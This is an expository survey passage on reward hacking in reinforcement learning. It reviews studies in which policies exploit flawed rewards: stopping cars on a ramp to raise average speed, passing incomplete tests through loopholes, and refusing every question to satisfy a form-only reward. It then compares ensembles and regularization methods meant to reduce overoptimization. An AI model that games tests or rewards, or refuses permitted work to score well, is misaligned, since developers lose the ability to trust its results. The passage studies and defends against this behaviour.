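The best-known evidence that more capable policies exploit more involves no learned reward model. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed reward functions for simulations of traffic, an epidemic, blood glucose control and a video game, then trained policies whose parameter counts varied by a factor of between 100 and 10,000. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as policies became more capable. In four of those five, it fell suddenly at some size, which they call a phase transition.

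In one traffic simulation, the policy controlled some of the cars joining a highway. The true goal was a short average commute, and the proxy was a high average speed. Small policies merged their cars and slowed the traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged, which can raise the average speed. In an invented example with 20 cars on the highway and one on the ramp, all 21 travel at 20 meters per second if the last car merges. If it stays on the ramp, the other 20 travel at 22, and the average over all 21 is almost 21. The proxy is higher, but the stopped car never finishes its commute.

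The smaller policies' behavior showed no sign of the coming change. In most of the nine cases, the proxy and the true reward were also strongly correlated, so an ordinary check of the reward function would have suggested that it was sound.

More capable policies did not always do worse. In the video game, one proxy rewarded survival with as little shooting as possible, and larger policies generally scored better on both the proxy and the true measure because they steered better. All nine rewards were short formulas, yet Pan and colleagues still found five failures.

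Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) found a similar pattern in language models. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, they trained models to write programs and rewarded them for passing an incomplete set of tests. The test software had known loopholes that let a program pass without solving the problem. By the end of training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model was exploiting the tests in 8% of its solutions, the 7-billion-parameter model in 48% and the 14-billion-parameter model in 65%.

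Three model sizes are too few to establish the threshold-like pattern that Beigi and colleagues describe. The rate rose by about 18 percentage points per doubling between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, a little over two doublings, and by 17 in the next doubling. A steady increase fits these figures equally well.

At regular points during training, the researchers asked the 14-billion-parameter model about a fixed set of programs. By about step 27, it was assessing whether a program really solved the task. By step 47 it was predicting what the tests would accept, and by step 103 it could explain how a wrong program might pass. It began exploiting the tests frequently only around step 164. The smallest model never developed much of this ability. These exploits take some skill to construct, unlike the content-free answers in Lyu and colleagues' experiments, which any language model can write.

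The model also kept this skill after the flawed reward was replaced. When Beigi and colleagues switched a model that was already exploiting the tests to a complete set of tests, the rate of exploitation fell from 40% to 3%. When they brought back the flawed tests, frequent exploitation returned within 22 steps. A developer who replaces a weak objective partway through training may therefore still have a policy that quickly exploits the next weak one.

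### Evidence that larger policies exploit less

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend. They trained models that read images as well as text to answer harmless questions and refuse dangerous ones. One reward scored only the form of the response and strongly favored refusals. A better one also checked keywords against a reference answer. A third added a keyword check for details from the image. The table shows the share of responses that a much larger model classified as reward hacking.

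| Policy size | Form only | With reference answer | With image keywords too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Larger policies hacked less under every reward, and the reward with the reference answer did best at every size. Adding the image keywords made the results worse, because a policy can mention objects without looking at the picture.

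The decline with size may partly reflect that larger models probably give fewer bad answers before training. Comparing each policy with its own starting point gives a less encouraging result. Under the form-only reward, 54.9% of the 32-billion-parameter policy's responses were worse than before reinforcement learning, compared with 26.4% when the reward used the reference answer.

This task also differs from the coding one in how much skill an exploit requires, so the two opposite trends are compatible. A small policy can refuse everything as easily as a large one can, and the large one has more to gain from honest answers. Getting around a test program, however, takes skill that small models lack.

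Among finished coding agents, too, the more capable ones seem to hack less. *SpecBench* (2026) reports that its measure of reward hacking was lower for models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. It also found that the worst gap grew with the size of the task, from 21 percentage points for programs under 10,000 lines to 100 points for those over 25,000. A more capable agent may lose its advantage if it takes on larger projects.

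Comparisons of finished models can't isolate the effect of size, however, because the models also differ in training and design. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, draws no general conclusion about the effect of scale from them. It reports that DeepSeek-V3 exploited a benchmark in 0.6% of cases, while R1-Zero, a version of it trained further with reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. Training alone can apparently change the rate more than twentyfold.

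### The capability gap or the objective itself

The finding that weaker judges are easier to exploit has two possible explanations. The policy may be more capable than the judge, or the judge may make many errors that any policy could use. Wang tried to separate these explanations but had no clean test of a judge weaker than the policy. The only judge smaller than its policy came from another model family and solved the problems about as well as the policy did. Wang did find that policies were not exploiting weak judges' poor arithmetic, since arithmetic slips turned up about as often with the 1.5-billion-parameter judge (10 of 40 cases) as with the 7-billion one (9 of 40).

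Exploitation seems to depend more on the reward model than on the gap between it and the policy. If the gap were the main cause, enlarging the policy should do about as much harm as shrinking the reward model. Gao and colleagues found that a policy five times as large made almost no difference to overoptimization, which changed smoothly with the size of the reward model. Mahmoud and colleagues found the same growth in exploitation across policies from 7 to 32 billion parameters, but roughly a threefold difference between two verifiers. In the story-writing runs, an 8-billion-parameter policy declined early under one 4-billion-parameter judge but not under another, although the gap in size was the same.

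*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It trained a 4-billion-parameter policy against seven versions of an exact, rule-based verifier, each with a different kind of flaw, and used the exact version to score every output for comparison. Training against one verifier that accepted answers too readily lowered the true reward in every repetition, and another of this type did more harm. The policy was the same size throughout, so the differences came from the verifiers.

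The objective's quality therefore explains more than the gap does, if quality means how well it scores the outputs this policy is likely to write. The policy's capability matters most when an exploit is difficult to construct, because a weak policy can't use a flaw that a strong one can. The largest policy in these training comparisons had 32 billion parameters, so the results can't rule out that far more capable policies would find such exploits in objectives that have held up so far.

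## Ensembles of small models against one large model

An exploit that works on one small reward model may fail on another. A developer who can't afford a large reward model could therefore train several small ones and combine their scores in an ensemble. How much this helps depends on the rule for combining the scores and on whether the models make the same mistakes.

### Rules for combining scores

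The simplest rule takes the mean of the members' scores. A more cautious rule takes the minimum. A third subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

penalized mean = mean − λ · variance,

where the variance is taken across the members and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The table applies these rules, with λ = 0.5, to invented scores from five members.

| Output | Members' scores | Mean | Minimum | Penalized mean |
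|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Exploit that fools one member | 0, 0, 0, 0, 10 | 2 | 0 | −6 |
| Good answer that one member underrates | 3, 3, 3, 3, −1 | 2.2 | −1 | 0.9 |
| Exploit that fools every member | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If the ensemble averages its members' scores, one large error is enough to rank the exploit above the ordinary answer. Using the minimum or the penalized mean prevents this, but also ranks the good answer below the ordinary one. No way of combining the scores helps if every member overrates the exploit.

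Taking the minimum score across an ensemble works only if the members score on a common scale. Training on comparisons doesn't ensure this, because adding a constant to all of a member's scores for a prompt doesn't change the loss. If one member's constant is five points lower than the others', its score will nearly always be the minimum. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal et al., 2023) avoids this by adding a term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

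### The experiments of 2023

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested all three rules with the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the gold model had 7 billion, and the proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. Each ensemble normally had five proxies of the same size, trained from the same pretrained model on the same data. They differed only in the random seed, which set the scoring layer's starting values and the order of the data. In some runs, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human labelers.

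With 44-million-parameter members and best-of-n up to n = 12,500, ensembles ended with gold scores about 30% higher than the average single reward model. With noisy labels, the advantage was about 75%. The gold score never declined when the ensemble used the minimum or the penalized mean of its members' scores, but it did decline with the plain mean when labels were noisy.

Overoptimization was harder to prevent with reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it with almost no loss in performance. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score. Ensembles of four and five members performed about equally well, and usually better than ensembles of three.

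The members' disagreement during training helps explain these results. With noisy labels, the variance among members grew about 2.5-fold when the policy optimized the mean, but only about 20% when it optimized the penalized mean. The policy optimizing the mean was apparently moving towards outputs that only some members overrated.

Ensembling helped larger reward models at least as much as small ones. The percentages below show how often the gold model scored the ensemble's output higher than that of a single reward model of the same size, with noisy labels and the penalized mean.

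| Size of each member | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 61% | 59% |
| 44 million | 58% | 63% |
| 1.3 billion | 74% | 63% |

Coste and colleagues conclude that ensembling and larger reward models bring separate gains that a developer can combine. They also find that validation loss did not predict which 44-million-parameter models would be overoptimized. The model with the highest loss was not overoptimized under best-of-n, while others with slightly lower losses were. This counts against the hypothesis of Gao and colleagues that reward models with equal loss are equally robust, though the differences in loss were small.

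To test whether ensemble members need to differ in more than fine-tuning, Eisenstein and colleagues compared ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members shared a pretrained model. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model.

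Reward models of the same size were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but they diverged once optimization began. When two 3-billion-parameter models each chose the best of 16 summaries, they picked the same one 57% of the time if they shared pretraining and 40% if they didn't. Ensembles also gave better results when their members were pretrained separately. In tests that selected the best of 64 summaries, a larger T5 reward model preferred the selected summary to the starting policy's 90.0% of the time when the scores of separately pretrained members were averaged, 87.3% when the members shared pretraining, and 85.3% when a single reward model was used.

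Some exploits still worked on every member. In dialogue, about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists, but after reinforcement learning against an ensemble, roughly half of the policy's answers were. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became short and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid factual errors. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy moves so far from the training data that all the members extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

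### The effective number of judges

Afrin and Shihab describe the benefit of averaging with a formula that survey statisticians have long used. Suppose J judges have errors with mean zero and variance σ², and the average correlation between two judges' errors is r. The variance of the mean error is the sum of all J² variances and covariances, divided by J²:

(Jσ² + J(J − 1)rσ²) / J² = σ² · (1 + (J − 1)r) / J.

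Independent judges would give σ²/J. The ensemble is therefore worth

J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)r)

independent judges. With J = 5 and r = 0.5, that is 5/3, or about 1.7. Ten such judges are worth 1.8 and a hundred are worth 1.98. However many the developer adds, J_eff never exceeds 1/r, which is 2 here. In the earlier bound on the winner's error, √(2v log K), the ensemble divides v by J_eff, so even an unlimited number of these judges would only allow a search to go from K candidates to K².

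This ceiling disappears if r is zero. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that with n unbiased reward models of suitable quality, the true score of a policy trained on their average approaches the best achievable score at a rate of 1/√n. It also notes that reward models fine-tuned from the same base tend to have correlated errors, which limit the gain.

The members' disagreement can't tell a developer how large the shared error is. Write each judge's error as c + u, where c is common to all of them and u is independent for each. Then

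variance of the mean error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u) · (J − 1)/J.

The common error c doesn't appear in the second formula because it shifts every score equally. With σ² = 1 and J = 5, raising r from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the variance of the mean error from 0.60 to 0.92 but lowers the expected disagreement from 0.40 to 0.08, so the members agree more even though their average is less reliable.

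Afrin and Shihab prove that no other statistic of the scores can reveal the shared error. If five judges all give an answer 3 points, the answer may be worth 3, or it may be worth 1 and every judge's score may be 2 points too high. The scores are identical in both cases, so telling the cases apart requires outside information, such as a true answer or a human rating, or an additional assumption about the errors.

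They also compared rules for combining judges on school math problems, using five judges and up to 32 candidate answers per problem. The full ensemble selected a correct answer about 3 percentage points more often than the average single judge, and it overestimated the quality of its choices less. No rule clearly beat the plain mean, but only 3% of the candidate answers were correct, so the test had little power to distinguish between the rules.

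### How much recent judges have in common

Later studies built ensembles of models from different companies, which should vary more than five copies of T5. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models from seven families on 1,000 items that ask whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more like them could raise that number to only about 2.6.

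The majority vote of the nine-judge panel was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. If the judges had the same individual error rates but made their errors independently, the vote would have been right on about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. On two related datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

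Verga and colleagues (2024) had earlier found that panels of smaller models outperform single large judges. Kohli reconciles the two results by noting that the earlier comparison was with the average judge, which a panel beats easily. A developer without labeled data doesn't know which judge is best, so a panel may still be the safer choice.

Combining models of different designs may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary AI judges with much cheaper models that return only probabilities for a fixed set of verdicts. When one of these cheaper models, Jev, was confidently wrong, the AI judges made the same error 96% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if their errors were independent.

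Mistakes in the human labels may account for some of this overlap, because a wrong label makes every judge that answers correctly look wrong in the same way. Afrin and Shihab prove that, in general, independent noise in the reference labels looks exactly like an error that all the judges share. The true ceiling on effective judges may therefore be somewhat higher than the measured one.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics against an ensemble of this kind. The reward was the average log-probability that four evaluators assigned to the answer being correct. The evaluators were the policy itself, a Llama model, a SmolLM model and a Mistral model. The reward curve was smoother than with a single evaluator, but accuracy still collapsed late in training while the reward kept rising. The policy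 had found formulaic reasoning that most of the evaluators scored highly.

The averaging rule was already fairly cautious, since a probability of 0.01 from one evaluator contributes −4.6 to the average while a confident approval contributes about 0. In a separate run where the policy was its own evaluator, showing the evaluator the true answer on 1% of prompts largely prevented the collapse, which adding three evaluators had not done.

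Ensembles have done better at choosing among finished answers. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) tested selection from 100 answers per question on four benchmarks. A plain average of ten leading reward models chose a correct answer 69.1% of the time, compared with 72.7% for the top-ranked reward model alone. The paper's method, Weaver, drops the least useful verifiers and gives more weight to the accurate ones. It reached 87.7% with a pool of 33 reward models and judges.

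Weaver estimates each verifier's accuracy mainly from how often it agrees with the others, assuming that verifiers err independently given whether the answer is correct. Verifiers that share a mistake would therefore look more accurate than they are. This matters more in reinforcement learning, where a policy can learn to exploit the shared mistake, than when the answers are fixed.

### Several small models against one large one

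None of these experiments was designed to compare a small-model ensemble with one larger reward model of the same total size. The published results of Eisenstein and colleagues allow an approximate comparison, because five T5 models of one size have slightly more parameters in total than one model of the next size. The ensembles in the table use the mean rule and separately pretrained members. Percentages show how often the larger T5 evaluator preferred the output to the starting policy's. The reinforcement learning figures are the highest average evaluator scores across the KL penalty strengths tested.

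| Task and method | Five of 220 million | One of 770 million | Five of 770 million | One of 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, best-of-64 | 72% | 79% | 85% | 85% |
| Dialogue, best-of-32 | 75% | 76% | 79% | 78% |
| Summaries, reinforcement learning | −0.34 | 1.51 | 2.04 | 1.73 |
| Dialogue, reinforcement learning | 1.75 | 1.83 | 2.29 | 2.32 |

An ensemble of five of the smallest models always did worse than one mid-sized model, despite having 43% more parameters in total. An ensemble of five mid-sized models roughly matched one of the largest, and did better on summaries under reinforcement learning. When the ensemble members shared their pretraining, the single larger model did better in all eight comparisons. The evaluator was also a T5 model trained on the same preferences, so it may have missed errors it shared with the reward models.

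This weakens a practical argument for ensembles. Coste and colleagues point out that a developer can fine-tune several copies of an existing model cheaply, whereas a larger reward model may require new pretraining. But copies of one model share their pretraining, and the ensembles whose members shared pretraining lost every comparison. A developer can now choose among many open models pretrained by different organizations, though Kohli's results suggest that their errors also overlap a good deal.

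An ensemble also needs more compute to score each output, although its members can run in parallel. Saad-Falcon and colleagues reduced the compute needed by training a 400-million-parameter model on Weaver's combined scores. This model kept about 98% of the ensemble's accuracy when selecting answers, but they did not test whether a policy could exploit it during reinforcement learning.

Theory favors the single large model, but often only slightly. Ruben, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles*, studied models that compute a fixed set of random features from the input and learn only how to weight them. For K such models of equal size, the average squared error is

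bias² + variance/K.

The variance comes from each member's particular random features, and the bias is the error that would remain after averaging infinitely many members. For a fixed total number of features, Ruben and colleagues proved that one large model has the lowest error if its regularization is well tuned. Splitting it into an ensemble raises the error only slightly as long as each member still has many more features than there are training examples. With fewer features than examples, the members' bias can dominate, and the error rises more on difficult tasks. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2024) found that ensembles of neural networks and larger single networks with the same number of parameters performed about equally well.

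Reward models usually have far more parameters than training comparisons, which suggests that dividing one into several smaller models should do little harm. However, a small model may have failed to learn things in pretraining that no number of comparisons will teach it. Both theoretical results also concern average error on ordinary data, whereas training pushes a policy toward the reward model's worst errors.

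### What averaging leaves in place

In the earlier example of answer length, linear rewards fitted to different samples would share a bias that the policy could exploit, so their mean, minimum and penalized mean would all lead it to write ever longer answers. The flexible rewards A and B have exactly opposite errors, so their mean equals the true score at every length. Their minimum equals B's score beyond 300 words, and a policy trained on it would still write answers of nearly the best quality. Averaging can cancel the members' errors only if they have enough capacity to make different ones.

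In the T5 experiments on summarization with reinforcement learning, replacing a single reward model with an ensemble of five separately pretrained ones raised the best evaluator score by 0.05 for the smallest models, 0.53 for the middle size and 0.64 for the largest. The smallest models apparently shared a weakness that averaging could not remove. In dialogue, however, the gains were 0.32, 0.46 and 0.33 from smallest to largest, with no clear trend.

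Small models may also have an advantage because the errors of large ones can be more alike. Rao and Callison-Burch cite a study of more than 350 language models in which larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. A group of small models could have less correlated errors (a lower r) but a larger error variance for each model (σ²), so the variance of their mean error could be higher or lower than that of a group of large models.

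Shared errors can also come from the training data, as with the reward model that favored apologies. None of these studies separated such errors from those that a larger member would have avoided. The list-shaped answers probably resulted from the data. Lists were rare and about equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so the comparisons gave a reward model of any size little evidence about when a list is unhelpful.

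## Regularization: limiting what the objective model can fit or reward

Developers can also regularize a single reward model to make it less likely to learn the wrong function. Regularization is any change to training that steers a model away from some of the functions its parameters could represent. It lowers the model's effective capacity, the range of functions that training is likely to produce, without changing the parameter count. Regularized models therefore help show whether a simpler reward model is easier to exploit when it is no smaller.

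### Narrowing what the reward model represents

An ordinary reward model turns a response into a long list of numbers, called its hidden state, and computes the score from that list. The list can carry almost any information about the response, relevant or not. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, put a noisy bottleneck between the hidden state and the score. For each response, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each of 128 numbers (the size that worked best). It then draws each number as μ + s·ε, where ε is standard normal noise, and a small network computes the score r from the draws. Training maximizes the average of

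log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) − β · [KL(chosen) + KL(rejected)].

The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry objective. Each KL term measures how far the distribution of the 128 numbers is from standard normal noise. For one number it equals

½(μ² + s² − 1 − log s²).

A number with μ = 0 and s = 1 for every response incurs no penalty and carries no information. One with μ = 2 and s = 0.1 carries precise information about the response and incurs a penalty of 3.8. Training therefore favors encoding a feature only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh its penalty.

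Miao and colleagues tested this with a policy and a proxy of 1.4 billion parameters each, a gold model of 7 billion, and a quarter of the labels flipped. The gold score fell late in training with a standard reward model but kept rising with the bottleneck.

The bottleneck removes information that doesn't help predict the labels. Labelers tend to choose longer answers, so length often helps, and nothing in the loss marks it as a shortcut. Even so, policies trained with the bottleneck wrote considerably shorter answers. Perhaps length adds little to the predictions once the model has learned the features that usually accompany it.

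In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, the latest test of the method, an overlapping team (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) trained four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and had GPT-4 compare their answers. The bottleneck easily beat a standard reward model without a KL penalty. Against a standard reward model with a KL penalty, the results depended on the task. For Qwen2.5-7B, the bottleneck won 62% of comparisons and lost 15% on helpfulness prompts, but won 30% and lost 38% on harmlessness prompts. It also lost narrowly on harmlessness with Llama 3 8B, so for these two models the KL penalty on the policy protected harmlessness at least as well as the bottleneck did.

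Another approach is to name the wrong feature and remove it. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave a 7-billion-parameter reward model two output layers, one for quality (Q) and one for length (L). The model predicts preferences from the sum Q + L, and training adds the penalty

|corr(Q, length)| − corr(L, length),

which pushes the quality score towards zero correlation with length and the length score towards perfect correlation. A further penalty keeps the two layers' weights at right angles. The developers then discard the length score and train the policy on Q alone.

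On test data, the rank correlation between reward and length (Kendall's tau) fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. When GPT-4 compared policies that wrote answers of similar length, those trained on Q generally did better, and a small group of human raters agreed.

The reward model still favored longer responses, however. On pairs where the labelers preferred the shorter response, its accuracy rose from 39% to 45%, which is still worse than guessing. The labelers chose the longer response in 66% of pairs. Together with the accuracies, this implies that the model chose it in about 73%, down from 78% before the change. This may be because the penalty measures correlation across a batch of different prompts, while a policy gains by lengthening its answer to the same prompt.

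Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, tried to preserve useful features instead of removing harmful ones. A new scoring layer starts with random weights, and training it can distort what the language model learned in pretraining. Their method, GRM, keeps the original layer that predicts the next word and trains both layers on the same hidden state, with the loss

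(1 − α) · preference loss + α · text loss.

In the version that worked best, the text loss falls as the model assigns higher probability to the chosen responses, so the hidden state must remain useful for writing text as well as scoring it.

With a 2-billion-parameter model and 400,000 comparisons, GRM raised accuracy on data like the training set only from 72.1% to 73.2%. On HHH-Alignment, a set of comparisons from a different source, it raised accuracy from 73.4% to 79.8%. When Yang and colleagues used 7-billion-parameter reward models to choose the best of up to 405 responses, the gold score rose by about 1.5 points with GRM and 0.5 with the standard model.

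The GRM model tested on RewardHackBench still did worse than another reward model of the same size, though the two were trained on different data.

### Merging several models into one

Developers can also turn an ensemble into a single model by averaging its members' parameters instead of their scores. WARM (Ramé et al., 2024) does this with reward models fine-tuned in different ways from the same starting point. Averaging the weights gives exactly the average score for a linear reward, but only approximately for neural networks, and only if the models have stayed close to one another. Averaging shrinks what one member learned by accident and keeps what all of them learned, including any error they share.

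In 2025, Miao and colleagues tested their bottleneck method against WARM, a single standard reward model, and an ensemble that averages scores, using four language models and four test sets. Judged indirectly, by the bottleneck's margin over each, WARM did better than the single model in 13 of 16 cases but worse than the ensemble in all 16. Merging seems to have kept only part of the ensemble's benefit. In their 2024 experiments, which used one language model and an ensemble with a penalty for disagreement, WARM did better than the ensemble on three of four test sets.

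Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, made the members differ more before merging them. They started from a fine-tuned language model and made eight copies, called experts, of the feed-forward network in each layer they converted. One shared expert processes every token, with a weight of 0.75. A router picks two, four or six of the other seven for each token, and these divide the remaining 0.25 among themselves. After training on preferences, the experts in each layer become one network again:

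merged parameters = 0.75 · shared expert + Σ gᵢ · expert i,

where the seven weights gᵢ sum to 0.25. Fu and Xue fitted these weights on 1,000 preference pairs and held everything else fixed. The merged model scores responses as fast as a standard one, while an ensemble of four took four times as long.

With TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters), GPT-4.1 nano preferred the policy trained with the merged model in 36% of comparisons and the one trained with a standard reward model in 21%. The rest were ties. These figures are for the version with six active experts. The merged model's gold score still fell after its peak, but it ended well above the standard model's.

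Merging may not be what prevented exploitation. When Fu and Xue left the six-expert model unmerged, the gold score peaked lower but generally kept rising throughout training. The standard model was also a weak baseline. On one set of helpfulness comparisons, it ranked only 45% of pairs correctly, worse than guessing, while the merged model ranked 58% correctly. The gold model was trained on the same preference data as the proxies, so it may share some of their errors.

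### Low scores where data are missing

A reward model can also learn to give low scores to outputs unlike its training data. This idea has a history in the design of molecules and materials, where researchers fit a model to measured designs and then search that model directly for a better one. The search tends to end at a design that the model overrates. Trabucco and colleagues proposed conservative objective models for this problem in 2021. During training, they start from known designs and follow the model's gradient towards higher predicted scores. They then minimize

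prediction error + α · (average score of the designs found − average score of the known designs).

The second term lowers the scores of designs the search is moving toward, and subtracting the average score of the known designs keeps the model from lowering every score.

In the earlier example of answer length, flexible rewards A and B have the same prediction error. The conservative term favors B, which did almost no damage, because B gives long answers lower scores. B is no simpler than A, since they differ only in the sign of one term.

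For language models, the search is the policy's training, so the corresponding method trains the reward model against an adversarial policy. Yang and colleagues start from this objective:

minimize over reward models: preference loss + γ · max over policies (average reward − β · KL).

GRM derives its text loss by substituting the known formula for the best policy under a given reward, which replaces the inner search for that policy with losses on text. But GRM then gives the two output layers separate parameters, so the text loss no longer directly lowers the score of anything a policy might exploit. Its results are therefore weak evidence for adversarial training. The judges fine-tuned to reject content-free answers provide more direct evidence, since they became harder to exploit, though not immune.

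Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, apply the low scores one token at a time. Their reward model has a second output layer, as in GRM, which estimates how likely each next token would be in the reward model's training data. If the data support a token, its value is the usual one, the reward the policy can expect after writing it. If they don't, the token gets the lowest possible value:

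Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[Q(s′, a′)] if the data support token a after text s

Q(s, a) = the minimum value otherwise.

Here s′ is the text with the new token added, a′ is the token after that, and γ discounts later rewards. Dai and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, this leads to the best policy among those that use only supported tokens. A KL penalty also discourages good answers that the reward model could score accurately, just because the starting policy rarely produced them.

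Their measurements support the distinction between supported and unsupported tokens. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 76% of comparisons when the responses contained only supported tokens, and on 58% otherwise. Responses with unsupported tokens also became more common during ordinary training. With proxies of 0.8, 1.1 and 2.7 billion parameters, the gold score rose throughout training under the new method, while most of the alternatives overoptimized.

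The rule can't correct the reward model's errors within the region that the training data support. For example, a long answer full of apologies may consist entirely of supported tokens, and if the reward model overrates apologies, the policy can still exploit that error.

In 2025, Miao and colleagues applied a similar penalty to whole responses. They subtract from the reward a multiple of a response's distance from the starting policy's responses, measured in the 128 bottleneck numbers and adjusted for how much each normally varies. Responses that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking were unusually far from the starting policy's responses. For Qwen2.5-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF, a second set of safety prompts, the bottleneck alone won 32% of comparisons against a standard reward model with a KL penalty and lost 36%. With the distance penalty, it won 36% and lost 21%.

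### Limiting the policy and leaving the objective alone

The KL penalty is the usual way to limit the policy. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, it acted like early stopping. It also raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence without improving the gold score, which widened the gap between the two.

In the noisy-label simulations of Miao and colleagues, a penalty of up to 0.001 made training with a standard reward model more stable, but stronger penalties lowered the final gold score. The standard model did worse at every penalty strength than the bottleneck model did without a penalty.

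*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more selective limit based on each response's advantage A, its score minus the average score of the responses to the same prompt. Training makes a response more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative, so an error in the sign pushes the policy the wrong way. The paper's method, SignCert-PO, estimates how easily the sign could flip.

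A reward model's last step is linear: the score is w·h + b, where h is the hidden state. The advantage is therefore w·(h − h̄), where h̄ is the average hidden state for the group. Changing w by a distance of at most ε can change the advantage by at most ε·‖h − h̄‖, so the smallest change that flips the sign is

Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖.

The method multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ. Suppose two responses both have an advantage of 0.5, their hidden states lie at distances 1 and 4 from the average, and ε is 0.2. Then Δ is 0.5 for the first and 0.125 for the second, and the multipliers are 0.6 and −0.6. Training still makes the policy more likely to produce the first response, though by less than it would without the multiplier, but it now makes the second response less likely.

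Ono and colleagues compared this method with standard training and with the token-level rule of Dai and colleagues, so their results are also an outside test of that rule. The table shows the share of prompts on which a gold model preferred the policy's output to a human-written one. In each row, the policy and reward model started from the same base model.

| Task and base model | Standard training | Supported tokens only | SignCert-PO |
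|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 21% | 40% | 60% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 67% | 78% | 66% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 64% | 50% | 72% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 90% | 63% | 91% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27% | 31% | 49% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 42% | 44% | 51% |

Restricting the policy to supported tokens improved summaries with the two smaller reward models and made them worse with the two larger ones. A larger reward model may still judge unfamiliar responses fairly well, so ruling them out would discard good outputs. The evidence for this explanation is weak, because the researchers ran the restriction only once in each of the larger settings and used a different gold model there.

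SignCert-PO also helped most where standard training did worst. With Pythia 1B, its final gold score was higher than the peak under standard training, so even stopping standard training at the best moment would not have matched it. A policy-side limit can evidently do more than the KL penalty did for Gao and colleagues. But SignCert-PO still needed a KL penalty, since the gold score collapsed with both methods when Ono and colleagues made that penalty very weak. The method also leaves a response's advantage almost unchanged when Δ is large, which can be the case even for a response that the reward model overrates by a wide margin.

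### Simplicity or the removal of wrong features

Cruder restrictions than GRM lowered accuracy, which suggests that simplicity is not what protects these reward models. Yang and colleagues froze the language model and trained only a small scoring network on top of it. This restricted the fit much more than GRM did and produced the least accurate reward model in their main comparison. It scored 66.4% on HHH-Alignment, against 73.4% for ordinary training and 79.8% for GRM. They also tried label smoothing, which discourages overconfident predictions of every kind. It slightly lowered accuracy on HHH-Alignment with both 400,000 and 40,000 comparisons. Because these figures measure only accuracy, the frozen model might have resisted exploitation better than they suggest, but the results give no sign of this.

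The methods that worked also relied on the reward model's capacity. To separate quality from length, a reward model must have learned enough about quality to judge it without using length, and *ODIN* assumes that a pretrained language model has learned this. In the simulations of Miao and colleagues, the bottleneck raised the final gold score for proxies of 70 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The larger proxies still did better than the smaller ones, so narrowing the representation and using a larger model each helped.

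Fu and Xue got the best final gold score with an intermediate amount of restriction, a weight of 0.5 on the shared expert. With a weight of 0.1, which leaves the specialized experts the most influence, the policy exploited the merged model late in training. A weight of 0.9 brings the model closest to an ordinary one and gave the lowest final gold score of the four weights they tried.

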